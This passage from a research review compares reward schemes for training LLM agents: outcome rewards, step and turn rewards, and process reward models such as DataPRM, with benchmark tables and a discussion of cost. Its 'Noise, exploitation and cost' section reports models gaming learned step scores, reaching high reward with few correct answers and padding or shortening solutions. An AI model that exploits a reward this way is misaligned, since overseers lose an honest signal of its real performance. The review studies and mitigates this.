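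Zhao and colleagues compared four methods with the same 9,000 training questions and the same software. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer. GiGPO compares steps from different trajectories that reached similar states, IGPO rewards a turn for making the correct answer more probable to the model, and Tree-GRPO compares branches. The table shows the average percentage of exactly matching answers on five sets of questions:

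| Model and format of tool calls | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The simple outcome reward was best in three of the five settings. IGPO did worst with the base model, whose own probabilities were probably too unreliable to show which searches had helped. The document collection mattered more than the choice of reward. The usual version of Wikipedia lacked documents needed for 3,321 of the training questions, and adding them improved results by 2 to 6 points.

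*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that evaluations still focus on final success, even though longer tasks make credit assignment harder. Zhao and colleagues also examined the agents' searches on 2,000 further questions. GiGPO raised the recall of supporting documents from 40.0% to 49.6%, while Search-R1 lowered it from 41.7% to 37.2%. Their answers were nonetheless about equally accurate (63.5% and 64.0%).

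Step feedback can also punish useful mistakes. An agent that wrongly guesses a column name in an unfamiliar file gets an error message that may help it find the right one. Qiu and colleagues found that process reward models built for general reasoning scored such steps as failures. The models also missed silent errors, where code ran normally but produced a wrong result. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that penalties for failed code execution reduced the performance of ToRL, an earlier method for training models to use a code interpreter.

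Qiu and colleagues therefore built DataPRM, a process reward model that runs code to check each step. It scores a correct step 1, a recoverable mistake 0.5 and an unrecoverable one 0. When choosing among 16 attempts at each task in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, DataPRM reached 40.9% accuracy. A majority vote reached 38.0%, and a process reward model for mathematics 18 times as large reached 29.1%.

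An agent trained on an equal mixture of the outcome reward and DataPRM's average step score reached 78.7% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8% on another, more than an agent trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent's choices became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, while the agent trained on the mixture continued to improve.

### Noise, exploitation and cost

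One remedy for noisy labels is to keep only those on which two sources agree. Zhang and colleagues kept solutions where the completion labels and the AI judge's labels located the first mistake in the same step. About 40% of the data remained, but training on it worked much better than training on all the completion labels and about as well as training on the judge's labels for the full dataset.

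Learned step scores are also easy to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models only on such scores and obtained rewards above 0.9 with less than 4% of answers correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that padded their solutions with extra steps under one reward and reduced them to a single step under another. Averaging step scores can encourage padding. If two of three steps are correct, adding seven trivial correct steps raises the average from 0.67 to 0.9. Multiplying step scores can encourage shortening. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, cutting a solution from ten steps to three raises the product from 0.60 to 0.86.

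The usual response is to keep an outcome check alongside the step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) does this because an outcome reward is hard to exploit when the checker is reliable, although that reward doesn't show which steps helped. DataPRM's training setup replaces the last step's score with the true outcome whenever the two disagree. This works when an answer can be checked, which may not be possible for an essay or a piece of advice.

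The expense and computation required for step and turn feedback are harder to avoid. *SCAN* (2025) describes human step labels as very expensive and completion labels as noisy and computationally demanding. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions. Computation grows faster when a method branches at every turn. With eight samples per turn, the method used by Wei and colleagues needs 8 trajectories for two turns but 4,096 for five. They also tested PPO, a learning algorithm that can use turn rewards without branching, and again found turn rewards better than outcome rewards. Checking steps by running code also takes time, and DataPRM uses about three times as many tokens per check as a process reward model that only reads the text.

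Newer methods try to get step feedback from outcome labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only 3,200 labelled solutions to train a model to reason explicitly about a solution's steps before judging it. The model reached an F1 score of 77.7 at finding mistakes, compared with 56.5 on the same benchmark for the model trained on human labels in the 2025 comparison. The 2026 model started from a newer language model, so the difference doesn't come only from the labels.

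For agents, *TRACE* (2026) estimates how predictable the correct answer is before and after each tool call. A call that makes the answer more predictable receives positive credit, one that changes nothing receives almost none, and one that makes the answer less predictable receives negative credit. This method needs neither step labels nor a separate judge. However, IGPO uses a similar idea, and its poor results with the weakest model suggest that the credit is unreliable when the estimates are poor.
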